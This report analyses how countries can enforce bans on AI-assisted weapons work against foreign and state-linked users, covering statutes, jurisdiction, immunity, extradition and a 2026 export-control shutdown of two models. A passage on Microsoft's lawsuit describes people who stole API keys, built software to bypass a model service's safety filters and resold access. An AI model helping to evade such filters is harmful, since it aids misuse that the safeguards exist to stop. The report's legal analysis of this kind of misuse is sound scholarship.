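# Enforcing national bans on weapons-relevant AI use against foreign and state-linked users

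## What does a ban on weapons-relevant AI use forbid, and who are the foreign users?

A national ban on weapons-relevant AI use is a law or order that forbids people to use artificial intelligence to help develop, make or use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, other military weapons, or highly destructive cyberattacks. Many of the users lawmakers have in mind live in other countries, and some work for foreign governments. How far a country can enforce its ban against these people depends first on what the ban forbids and who must obey it. Legislators and journalists use the word "ban" for rules that differ on both points.

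### How a user reaches a model

The core of a modern AI model is its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that a developer produces by training the model on text and other data. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The provider is the company that runs a model and lets others use it.

The American companies with the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly keep the weights on servers they control and sell access through an application programming interface (API). The customer sends a request over the internet, and the model runs on the provider's servers and returns an answer. Chat apps work in much the same way. Because every request passes through its servers, the provider can inspect, refuse or record requests and close the customer's account.

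Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. A user who has done so needs no account and sends the developer nothing, so the developer cannot inspect the use or withdraw access. A government can order a provider to cut off a customer's API access, but it has no comparable way to recall weights that users have already downloaded.

### Three rules under one name

A ban on the user's act works like any other criminal offence. The law forbids an act, such as making a nerve agent with a model's help, and the state then has to discover the act, prove it and take the person into custody. Custody is the hard part when the person never leaves a foreign capital.

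Other rules called bans apply to the provider instead of the user, or to the developer if that is a different company. They require the company to test the model for dangerous abilities, build in refusals, and watch for misuse. The state then needs power only over the company, which is often based in the country and has assets to lose. But a provider can break these rules without anyone building a weapon, and a determined user can get past a provider that took every reasonable precaution.

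An access restriction sorts people by who or where they are, regardless of what they intend. American law has long restricted access to dangerous pathogens this way. Section 175b of title 18, in the U.S. Code's *Biological Weapons* chapter (2017), bars "restricted persons" from possessing or shipping the agents on a government list. These include people with serious criminal convictions, foreign nationals without permanent residence whose home country the Secretary of State has found to support terrorism repeatedly, and anyone who acts for such a country's government. A microbiologist from one of those countries breaks this rule by keeping a listed culture even if she means no harm, while a citizen with a clean record who plans to kill people does not, though he may well break the weapons statute two sections earlier. The US order of June 2026 that took two AI models offline worldwide was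 also an access restriction, as is the November 2026 rule on renting advanced chips.

### What the weapons statutes already prohibit

Most of the first kind of ban is already law, in statutes that do not mention AI. Section 175 makes it a crime to knowingly develop, make, stockpile, transfer, acquire or hold a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. It also covers knowingly helping "a foreign state or any organization" to do so, as well as attempts, threats and conspiracies. A lesser offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, covers holding an agent of a type or quantity that has no reasonable peaceful justification, even without proof that the holder meant to build a weapon. The main prohibition reads the same in a more recent edition, the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons*.

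The U.S. Code covers chemical weapons separately in section 229, *Prohibited activities*. This section adds use and threatened use to the forbidden acts, and applies to anyone who knowingly assists or induces another person "in any way" to commit them. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual*, an archived guide for prosecutors, lists related statutes on nuclear materials and on weapons of mass destruction generally, which have some reach abroad when the offender or the victim is American. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to break into or damage computers, whatever tool the intruder uses.

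Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 similarly forbids anyone to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain a biological agent or toxin of a type and in a quantity that has no peaceful justification, or equipment designed to deliver one for hostile purposes. Australia's Weapons of Mass Destruction (Prevention of Proliferation) Act 1995 applies to suppliers. It forbids a person to supply goods or services to someone else while believing or suspecting, on reasonable grounds, that the goods or services will or may assist a weapons programme.

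Someone who cultures a pathogen for an attack commits the same crime whether they learned the method from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague. A new offence that merely added the words "by means of artificial intelligence" would change little for them. Existing law does have gaps, though, and they matter more for AI than they did for fermenters and precursor chemicals.

The statutes punish weapons work, but someone may consult a model long before any such work starts. Someone who asks how to grow a dangerous organism and then does nothing has probably not committed a criminal attempt. A prosecutor would need to show an agreement with others, a threat, knowing assistance to somebody else's programme, or a real step towards the weapon. A ban that named AI could make the request itself an offence, but it would also cover students, novelists and vaccine researchers.

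Providers also mostly escape liability, because the American provisions require knowledge, which a company answering millions of requests a day rarely has. The Australian test of reasonable suspicion is easier to meet. API access seems to be a "service" in the ordinary sense, although no court appears to have ruled on this.

The widest gap concerns weapons that states may lawfully have. No general criminal law forbids a foreign army from designing its own artillery shells or drones, with or without AI, so a country that wants to keep its models out of that work has to rely on access restrictions.

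### Bans that name AI

As of December 2026, no country appears to have enacted a criminal ban that names AI and forbids people to use it for weapons of mass destruction. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes nearest in form, because its Article 5 forbids people to use certain systems as well as to sell them. It covers practices such as social scoring and some kinds of manipulation, but not weapons design. Article 2 also excludes any system in so far as anyone, whether a ministry or a private firm, markets or uses it exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The Act still covers products with both civilian and military purposes, but not a weapons institute's use of a model purely for defence work. A private individual who uses a model to make poison could hardly claim the exemption, but none of the Act's prohibitions is aimed at that use either.

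For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act places duties on the provider, who must assess and reduce "systemic risks". Other laws usually take the same approach. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American state laws and foreign ones by the Washington think tank CSIS, found a shared core of duties for companies: a written safety framework, public disclosure of it, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Nearly all the laws it examined also require developers to protect model weights against unauthorised access.

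The bills in Washington mostly follow the same pattern. The talks most closely linked to weapons were in the Senate, between Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, reported that Klobuchar was working on a bill to address catastrophic risks from AI-enabled nuclear or biological threats. The Saudi newspaper Okaz, relaying a Reuters report, also listed sophisticated cyberattacks among the risks and described a plan for scientists at the US national laboratories to test the strongest models before wide release.

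The negotiators would have addressed those dangers with a "duty of care". Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send government auditors to test its products. The senators were also debating a power to block the release of unsafe models, which companies could challenge in federal court, and a bar on states enforcing some of their own AI laws. These accounts describe no new offence for the person who misuses the model.

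At the end of September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill and that any committee vote would wait until after the November elections. Those elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. In November, Cruz spoke of common ground on catastrophic risk "in the next Congress", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) still found no clear consensus on what a final law would contain. President Trump, who can veto any bill that passes, had told reporters in September that existing authorities were adequate. The statutes above give that claim some support for users of weapons-relevant AI, but much less for the duties of developers.

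The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban a type of AI system rather than weapons-relevant use. According to their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would forbid anyone to develop or deploy "superintelligence", roughly a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks or that could disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals who evade the bill would face up to 20 years in prison. A chemist abroad who asks one of today's models for help with a nerve agent would not violate it, as long as that model falls short of the definition. Global News reported that the two lawmakers introduced the bill in September 2026. It lapses with the old Congress in early January, but Sanders intends to revive it in the new one, according to TechRadar's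 *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

The *AI Threat Prevention Act* appears to be a private organisation's proposal rather than a third bill. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, published it on 4 December 2026 with no congressional sponsor or bill number. The named author, Hamza Chaudhry, is the Institute's US policy specialist, according to Time's *Hamza Chaudhry* profile. The Institute routinely drafts laws, and in July 2026 it published a model product-liability bill for state legislatures (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The December proposal, according to its own summary, cites cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons as reasons to act. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems in question, and it would ban the most dangerous systems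 outright, regardless of who uses them or for what purpose.

A few other proposals come closer to restricting users. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, mentions a framework by Senator Mark Warner that would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. This could cover people who make or spread tools for misusing a model. Proposals in Congress that expressly target foreigners do so by restricting access. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a revised AI OVERWATCH Act that would permanently ban sales of top-end AI chips to China and bar anyone from giving users there remote access to such chips. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* summarises a proposal by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, for the US and Chinese governments to agree to ban certain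 dangerous uses of AI, such as designing biological weapons. Such an agreement would bind the foreign state itself, which no domestic statute can do without that state's cooperation.

### Five types of foreign user

A "foreign user" can be a person or organisation abroad, or a foreign national inside the country that made the ban. A state-linked user is part of a foreign government, works for one, or is owned or directed by one. Most of the cases that enforcers face involve five types of user.

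Private users abroad act on their own behalf. Some are lone extremists or criminals, but far more are ordinary customers with no bad purpose. If a user is dangerous, his government may be willing to help catch him, since it probably outlaws biological weapons too.

A company controlled from a restricted country is harder to classify. A restricted country here is one to which the banning country limits exports of sensitive technology, as the United States does with China. The company may be registered and keep its office and bank account elsewhere, but it belongs in this category because of who owns or directs it. It may be purely commercial, and is state-linked only if a government owns or directs it.

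An institute or contractor working for a state is outside the formal government but does its work. Examples include a university laboratory with a defence contract and a firm that breaks into computers for an intelligence service. Many of their requests to a model may look ordinary because they are for routine research or programming.

A state organ is a part of the government, such as a ministry, the armed forces or an intelligence agency. International law gives it protections from foreign courts that private users lack. It can also pay for its own computers and run open-weight models on them.

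The foreign national inside the banning country, such as a doctoral student or an engineer on a work visa, differs from the other four because the police can arrest her. Criminal law applies to her as it does to a citizen, so a prohibition on the act raises no special difficulty. An access restriction is harder to apply, because a provider that must exclude foreigners needs to know her nationality, and neither her home address nor her computer's location reveals it.

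The types of foreign user overlap. A doctoral student may hold a scholarship that requires her to report to a military institute at home, and a private hacker may sell to both an intelligence service and thieves. In such cases, the useful facts are where the person is and whom they are acting for at the time, but a provider that sees only an account name and a payment card may know neither.

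## Can a foreign user be prosecuted?

To prosecute a foreign user, a country needs a law that applies to what the user did, a court with authority to try the case, and some way to get hold of the defendant. Lawyers call these prescriptive, adjudicative and enforcement jurisdiction, and a country can have one without the others. Congress can write a statute that covers a chemist in Tehran, and a grand jury can charge him under it, but American police cannot arrest him there.

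### When a country's law may apply abroad

International law leaves legislatures fairly free to criminalize conduct abroad. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1927. A French steamer had struck a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turks. After the steamer reached Constantinople, Turkey arrested and convicted its officer of the watch, and France objected that Turkey had no jurisdiction. The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

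The Court held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. It also held that a state may apply its law, in its own courts, to things people did elsewhere, unless international law forbids it. Later treaties reversed the result for collisions at sea, and many lawyers think the Court stated this freedom too broadly. In practice, governments justify laws that apply abroad on one of a few accepted grounds, and other governments object when none applies.

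Territory is the least disputed basis for jurisdiction. It covers acts inside the country and, in most legal systems, acts abroad that take effect there. A hacker in Minsk who shuts down a hospital in Ohio falls under American law on this basis. A state may also apply its laws to its own citizens wherever they are. Jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality is more contested, though states now mostly accept it for terrorism and other serious violence. Under the protective principle, a state may punish foreigners abroad for attacks on its security or basic functions, such as forging its currency. Universal jurisdiction requires no link to the prosecuting state, but it covers only a short list of crimes, which includes piracy, genocide and torture but does not clearly include making a biological weapon.

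American courts also presume that Congress legislates only for US territory unless a statute clearly indicates otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court used this presumption to reject a fraud claim by Australian investors over shares they had bought in Australia. Under *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), a judge first looks for a clear sign that Congress meant the statute to apply abroad. If there is none, the judge identifies the statute's "focus", the conduct it mainly regulates, and asks whether that conduct took place in the United States.

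An older exception covers crimes against the government itself. In *United States v. Bowman* (1922), the Court allowed charges over a plan, made aboard a ship bound for Brazil, to defraud a government-owned shipping company. It reasoned that people can commit such crimes anywhere, so Congress must have meant the law to apply abroad even though the law did not say so.

### What the weapons statutes cover

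Section 175 of the U.S. Code, which bans biological weapons, applies abroad only when the offence is "committed by or against a national of the United States". The wording dates from 1990, when Congress created the offence.

The statute therefore covers an American who cultures anthrax in Jakarta for an attack. It covers an Indonesian who does the same only if the offence is "against" an American. That word fits an attack with a victim better than it fits making or storing a weapon, where prosecutors would probably have to show that the maker or holder meant it for use against Americans. A green-card holder does not count as a national for this purpose, so one who works on a weapon abroad is treated like the Indonesian.

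Section 229, on chemical weapons, uses the same grounds and adds attacks on US government property anywhere. Section 831, on nuclear materials, goes further and also applies to a foreigner who commits the offence abroad and is later found in the United States. A similar clause in section 175 would close much of the gap on paper. However, the nuclear clause rests on a 1980 treaty whose parties agreed to prosecute or extradite any offender they find on their soil. The biological and chemical weapons treaties contain no such agreement, so other states would have a stronger case for objecting if Congress copied the clause.

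Section 832, a less familiar statute, applies more directly to state-linked users. It punishes people who take part in, or give material support to, the weapons-of-mass-destruction programme of a "foreign terrorist power". That means a designated terrorist organisation or a state on the US list of terrorism sponsors, which includes Iran and North Korea but not China or Russia. The section covers conduct abroad regardless of the offender's nationality, but it requires the offender to be within the United States or "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". It is unclear what that phrase means for a foreigner working in his own country.

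British law is broadly similar. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 applies abroad only to "United Kingdom persons", chiefly British nationals and companies incorporated in Britain. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, however, British courts can try a foreigner for a biological or chemical weapons offence committed anywhere if he acted for terrorist purposes. Under a 2001 statute, someone in Britain who assists a foreigner's biological, chemical or nuclear weapons work overseas commits an offence, even if British law does not apply to the foreigner. Australia's Crimes (Biological Weapons) Act 1976 likewise applies to Australian citizens abroad. The Australian proliferation Act of 1995 punishes suppliers, so a foreign customer does not break it merely by using an Australian company's service.

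Destructive cyberattacks raise the fewest difficulties, because the damage usually occurs in the country that wants to prosecute. Since 2001 the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has also covered computers outside the United States if their use affects American commerce or communications.

### What treaties oblige states to criminalise

The statutes apply to citizens abroad more readily than to foreigners abroad, partly because the treaties behind them do too. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention (1972) requires each party to prohibit and prevent the development, production and possession of biological weapons on its territory and anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. It does not specify criminal law, though many parties have read it that way. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) explicitly requires parties to enact penal legislation for their own territory and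 extend it to their own nationals everywhere. Neither treaty requires a state to punish foreigners for what they do abroad.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires all UN members, including those that never joined the weapons treaties, to adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to assist or finance such work. The resolution defines a non-state actor as someone not acting under the lawful authority of any state. This leaves a large gap for state-linked users, because a scientist at a government weapons institute can claim to have that authority. One could argue that no state, or at least no party to the Biological Weapons Convention, can lawfully authorize making biological weapons, but the scientist's own government is unlikely to agree.

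These duties help most with private users. Extradition generally requires that the act be a crime in both countries. Nearly every state must outlaw private work on these weapons, so a country that receives an American extradition request should have a matching offence in its own law. The Budapest Convention of 2001 similarly requires its parties, which do not include Russia or China, to outlaw hacking. No comparable treaty requires states to outlaw the design of ordinary weapons.

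### The same act by five users

When a foreigner uses an American model, the model probably runs on a server in the United States, which may be the only link to US territory. Prosecutors could argue that part of the offence therefore took place there. That argument looks weak for section 175 under the *RJR Nabisco* test, because the statute mainly regulates making and holding the biological agent, which happened in the foreign laboratory.

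A fraud charge may work better. A user who lies about his identity to open an account deceives an American company over American networks, and appeals courts have upheld wire-fraud convictions of foreigners where US wires were a core part of the scheme. The wire-fraud statute protects only money and property, however, so a court would still have to accept that access to a model is property.

The table below applies section 175 to non-American users who each grow a pathogen for use as a weapon, with help from an American provider's model. Their intended victims are not American. The foreign national inside the banning country does this in the United States, and the other users do it in their own countries.

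| User | Does section 175 apply? | Possible immunity | Most realistic route to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private user abroad | No | None | Prosecution by the home state |
| Company controlled from a restricted country | Not to work done abroad; yes to any part done in the United States | None for a private company; a state-owned one may claim it for non-commercial work | Fines on assets within US reach; arrest of managers who travel |
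| Institute or contractor working for a state | No, though section 832 might apply if the state is a listed sponsor of terrorism | Staff may claim it for work done on the state's behalf | Arrest of staff who travel |
| State organ | No, with the same possible exception | Strong for the state itself; officials can claim it for official acts | Very little while officials stay at home |
| Foreign national inside the banning country | Yes, because the act took place there | None, unless she is a diplomat | Ordinary arrest and trial |

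If the weapon is meant to be used against Americans, section 175 probably applies to everyone in the table, but the ways to punish them stay much the same. US courts have accepted cases with little connection to the country beyond the intended victims. Monzer al-Kassar, a Syrian arms dealer living in Spain, agreed to sell missiles to men he believed were Colombian guerrillas who wanted to shoot at Americans. The buyers were working for US drug agents. Spain extradited him in 2008, and in 2011 a federal appeals court in New York upheld his conviction because he had meant to harm American citizens and interests, even though the dealing took place abroad.

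### Getting hold of the defendant

American federal courts cannot begin a criminal trial without the defendant present, although the way he was brought to court rarely prevents a trial. Some other countries hold trials in absentia. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian this way for their part in shooting down flight MH17 over Ukraine, but none of them has served any of his sentence.

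Extradition is the usual way to bring someone to court from abroad. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and Russia's constitution and China's extradition law also forbid the extradition of their citizens. France and several other European countries have similar rules, but they generally undertake to prosecute the person at home instead. The table's distinction between private and state-linked users is important here because Russia or China might prosecute a lone extremist, who threatens them too, but would be unlikely to prosecute a contractor who was carrying out instructions.

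That leaves arrest in a third country. Xu Zewei, a Chinese citizen in his thirties, is the best recent example. A grand jury in Houston indicted him and another man, Zhang Yu, in November 2023, and prosecutors kept the charges secret. In July 2025 Xu flew to Italy on his honeymoon, and police arrested him in Milan. His wife later wrote that the couple would never have left China if they had known about the warrant, according to World Journal's *明知被美通緝仍出國？*

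The U.S. Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* alleges that Xu worked for a Shanghai company called Powerock and hacked American universities in 2020 to steal COVID-19 research, on the orders of the Shanghai bureau of China's Ministry of State Security. It also ties him to HAFNIUM, a campaign that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email server software and, by the FBI's count, compromised more than 12,700 American organisations. Xu pleaded not guilty and says the Italian police detained the wrong man, according to Cluley (2026) in *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges*.

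Xu's extradition took almost ten months. An Italian court ruled in April 2026 that Italy could hand him over, and Giorgia Meloni's government then decided to do so, according to Bloomberg's *Italy Decides to Extradite Chinese Man US Wants for Hacking* (2026). A government that fears retaliation can refuse at this stage, even after judges have agreed. RIA Novosti's *Обвиняемый в кибершпионаже китаец предстанет перед судом в Хьюстоне* (2026), which drew on the court file, gave 6 July 2026 as the date for a jury trial. No verdict appears to be public as of December 2026. Zhang was still at large when Xu reached Houston.

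Even after a conviction, a foreign state can get its hackers back early if it holds foreigners to exchange for them. Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, in 2018. An Ohio jury convicted him in 2021 of plotting to steal aviation secrets, and he was sentenced to 20 years. The United States released him in a prisoner exchange in 2024. Swiss police arrested Vladislav Klyushin, a Russian businessman whose firm worked for the Russian government, while he was on a skiing trip in 2021. A Boston jury convicted him of trading on hacked company reports, and the United States released him in another exchange in 2024.

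Prosecutors can try a company without having anyone in custody, because the company appears through its lawyers. In November 2026 a Brooklyn jury convicted the Chinese technology group Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets, nearly eight years after the first charges became public. The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026) reports that the trial had no human defendants. Canada had arrested the best-known person charged in the case, Huawei's finance chief Meng Wanzhou, in 2018 at American request, but prosecutors dropped her case under a deal that let her return to China in 2021.

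The jury also convicted three Huawei affiliates but acquitted the company of racketeering, the broadest charge (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). Huawei plans to appeal. Sentencing is due in September 2027, and the penalty could reach billions of dollars. Such a threat matters to a multinational with banks, patents and customers around the world, but a small front company with a rented office would probably just close.

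### Immunity for states, their companies and their officials

Under international law, one state's courts do not normally judge another state's governmental acts. In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 covers civil suits against foreign states and the companies they own. Two Supreme Court decisions have left most questions about criminal cases to older, judge-made law.

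*Samantar v. Yousuf* (2010) concerned a former Somali prime minister who was living in Virginia when Somalis sued him over torture. The US Supreme Court held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects states and not individual officials, whose immunity depends on the common law.

The other case involved Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank that US prosecutors charged in 2019 with helping Iran evade sanctions by laundering about $1 billion in oil proceeds. The Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the Act does not apply to criminal cases and sent the question of common-law immunity back to the appeals court, according to The Federal Docket's *Halkbank v. United States*. The appeals court had earlier taken the view that the executive branch's decision to prosecute rules out immunity, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

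In October 2024 the appeals court again ruled against Halkbank. Arnold & Porter's *The Second Circuit Rules Halkbank Lacks Sovereign Immunity From Criminal Prosecution* (2024) stresses that the ruling covered commercial, not governmental, conduct. Lawfare reported that the bank asked the Supreme Court to hold that state-owned entities have absolute immunity from prosecution. On 6 October 2025 the justices declined to hear the case, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Second Circuit ruling* (2025).

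A state-owned company that resells access to AI models would therefore have a weak claim to immunity in New York. A state laboratory that uses a model to design a weapon would have a stronger claim, because arming the state is a core government function. The Halkbank rulings don't settle whether such a laboratory would be immune.

Serving heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers are immune from foreign prosecution for all acts while they hold office, and accredited diplomats have a similar immunity in the country that receives them. Other officials can claim immunity only for official acts, and the extent of that immunity is disputed. The UN's International Law Commission adopted a draft list of exceptions in 2022 that included genocide, war crimes and torture, but not hacking or the development of prohibited weapons. The United States has nonetheless charged serving foreign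 officers with hacking since 2014, so it evidently does not regard immunity as a bar. American judges have had little chance to rule on this because those officers do not appear in court.

Even a state that catches foreign intelligence officers may choose to expel them rather than prosecute them. In April 2018, the Dutch military intelligence service caught four Russian military intelligence officers who were carrying out an operation against the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The Netherlands expelled them, and the Dutch prime minister later defended the decision by saying that the case had not been a criminal inquiry.

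### Proving that a state stood behind the account

A prosecutor often does not have to prove a state's role. The main offence in section 175 depends on what the defendant made and why, not on who employed him. The state's role becomes an element only if he is charged with helping a foreign state. Leaving the state out of the charge also gives the defence less material for an immunity claim.

In May 2019, prosecutors charged a Chinese national with hacking the insurer Anthem and stealing data on nearly 80 million people. Researchers had previously linked the breach to Chinese state-sponsored hackers (Maurer and Hinck, *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?*, 2019), but the indictment did not accuse the Chinese government.

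Prosecutors who want to name the state need evidence they can show in public. A grand jury must find probable cause, and a trial jury must be sure beyond reasonable doubt. Intelligence agencies may know which ministry paid for an operation but refuse to reveal how they know. The indictment of Xu Zewei suggests the kind of evidence prosecutors need instead. It describes dated exchanges in which he confirmed to a security officer that he had broken into a university's network, and the officer directed him three days later to particular researchers' mailboxes.

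A provider's records can show what a user asked, when, from which internet address and with which payment card, but they would not normally connect the account to a ministry. For that, investigators need messages or documents from the user's side. In a weapons case they also need proof of purpose, because Section 175 exempts protective, research and other peaceful work, as the Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* explains. A government institute will say that it was developing vaccines, and if its staff asked a model only for help with routine laboratory problems, their requests would fit that explanation.

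### The record of charges against state-linked hackers

No foreign user appears to have faced trial for using an AI model to help a state build a weapon. The closest comparable cases are those of hackers the United States has accused of working for foreign governments.

Hinck and Maurer (2020), in *Persistent Enforcement*, collected charges unsealed from 2014 onwards in which prosecutors alleged that a foreign state was responsible or the researchers had reason to suspect it. They found 24 cases against 93 foreign nationals. Seven cases concerned Chinese hackers, seven Iranians, six Russians, three Syrians and one a North Korean. The authorities had arrested 6% of the people charged, which is five or six people. The arrests listed in the study were of a businessman and other freelancers or proxies. None of the charges named a high-ranking official.

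Internet Governance Project's *Are indictments in absentia an effective deterrent for cyber attacks* (2019) reached a different count from Hinck and Maurer's, finding 39 cyber indictments since 2014, only 14 of them against state-backed actors. The counts differ partly because Hinck and Maurer also included online influence operations and cases where they inferred the state link themselves.

The pattern since then looks much the same, although there seems to be no newer count of arrests as complete as Hinck and Maurer's. In March 2025 prosecutors charged two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security and eight employees of i-Soon, a company that sold hacking services to the Chinese government. All ten were at large when CyberScoop reported the charges. The charges came with a reward of up to $10 million for information on state-directed attacks against critical infrastructure. Including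 Xu Zewei and Zhang Yu, police caught one of twelve defendants.

These figures can mislead in both directions. Researchers can count only charges that prosecutors have made public, and some indictments stay sealed while the police wait for a suspect to travel. But most operations never lead to charges. *To Catch a Hacker*, by the Washington think tank Third Way, estimated in 2018 that less than 1% of malicious cyber incidents led to any enforcement action against the attackers. That estimate covers all kinds of incidents, including a great deal of ordinary crime.

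### Are charges worth bringing without an arrest?

Prosecutors who bring these charges mostly know that the defendants will stay at home. They justify the charges first by the effect on the defendant, who can no longer travel safely to any country that might extradite him and may lose foreign bank accounts and job offers. These losses matter more to a contractor in his thirties than to a colonel, who probably could not travel freely anyway. Liberty Times' *中國駭客遊歐被逮 美引渡到案* (2026) reports that an FBI official used Xu's extradition to warn other Chinese hackers that their protection ends when they leave the country.

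Charges also expose hackers and their methods. Those brought against Russian officers over the 2018 operations made their names public, and the investigative group Bellingcat then found 305 likely colleagues in a vehicle register. Technical details in an indictment help companies recognise the same intruders later. A public charge can also support a sanctions listing or the seizure of internet domains. Luke Dembosky, a former senior Justice Department official, argues in The Record's *How the Justice Department Is Stepping up Its Efforts* that naming hackers shows adversaries that the United States can identify them and will hold them to account.

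In one case, charges may have changed a government's policy. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese army officers for stealing commercial secrets. Hinck and Maurer think the charges contributed to the pressure that led China to agree in September 2015 to stop hacking for commercial gain. That agreement had broken down by late 2018.

Critics call the practice a hollow ritual, and the evidence on deterrence mostly supports them. The security company CrowdStrike concluded that indictments had "not yet halted or deterred" state-sponsored hacking in 2018, according to Federal Times' *New report questions effectiveness of cyber indictments* (2019). Hinck and Maurer, who favour charges as one tool among several, also found that the consequences of charges were not severe enough to make governments stop.

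Charges are also slow. Russian officers hacked the Democratic National Committee in 2016, and the United States did not indict them until the summer of 2018. A two-year delay may be tolerable for identifying a thief, but it is far too long if the aim is to stop someone from developing a weapon.

Other states may also respond by bringing similar charges. In 2020 Hinck and Maurer found no adversary that had charged American officials in return. In April 2025 police in the Chinese city of Harbin put three people on a wanted list, saying that they worked for the US National Security Agency and had hacked the Asian Winter Games.

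Both sides of this debate tend to overlook that announcing charges can warn a defendant not to travel. Xu went to Italy on his honeymoon because, according to his wife, he did not know about the charges. If prosecutors had announced them in 2023, they would have gained publicity but probably would not have caught him. Keeping charges secret may well be the better choice for a private contractor who likes to travel, but prosecutors lose little by announcing charges against an officer who will never leave his home country.

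### Civil suits by providers

A provider can sue foreign users without waiting for a prosecutor. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they had stolen API keys, the passwords that let paying customers' software use a model, and used them to get into its Azure OpenAI service. It also alleged that they then built software to get around the safety filters and sold access to others. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website at the centre of the scheme. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

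The customers had been making sexual images of celebrities, but the method would work equally well against resellers whose customers design weapons. A civil plaintiff has to meet a lower standard of proof than a prosecutor, and it can sue unnamed defendants and use the court's powers to identify them. If a defendant in Iran ignores the suit, the court can give judgment without him. He may never pay, but domain registrars and hosting companies in the United States will obey the court's orders.

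Government contractors can also face such suits. WhatsApp sued the Israeli spyware firm NSO Group in 2019 for using WhatsApp's servers to break into users' phones. NSO argued that it shared the immunity of its government customers, but a federal appeals court rejected this in 2021. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in 2025. The judge later cut the punitive damages to about $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp.

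Suits against a foreign government itself usually fail. An American citizen in Maryland sued Ethiopia for infecting his computer with spyware and recording his calls. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2017. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 lifts a foreign state's immunity for this type of wrong only if all of it took place in the United States, and the people who sent the spyware were abroad.

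## What happened when the United States shut foreigners out of two models?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off every foreign user of two AI models in under five hours. Every American user lost access too, although the order did not require that. The department could act quickly because it gave its order to a company in San Francisco and did not have to find any of the users. By comparison, American prosecutors needed almost two and a half years to bring Xu Zewei to Houston after a sealed indictment. The June shutdown appears to be the only full test so far of an access restriction based on nationality.

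The company was Anthropic, and the models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use its models to find and patch flaws before attackers exploit them. It released Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like work on a cyberattack.

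### How an is-informed letter works

Export controls normally rest on published rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of technology with both civilian and military uses, and lists controlled items in its Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter looks up its product and the destination to see whether it needs a licence. It also needs a licence for unlisted items if it knows the customer will use them for some dangerous purposes, such as missile programmes.

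An is-informed letter is for cases where BIS sees a risk that the exporter may miss. Existing regulations let BIS tell a company that particular transactions need a licence, and the requirement applies once the company receives the notice. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS therefore does not need to draft a new rule, publish it and open it to comment. The letter is confidential and binds only the company that receives it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, according to S&P Global (2026).

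BIS had used the tool on AI hardware before. In August 2022 it sent Nvidia a letter to stop sales of its best AI chips to China, and about six weeks later it published a rule for the whole industry.

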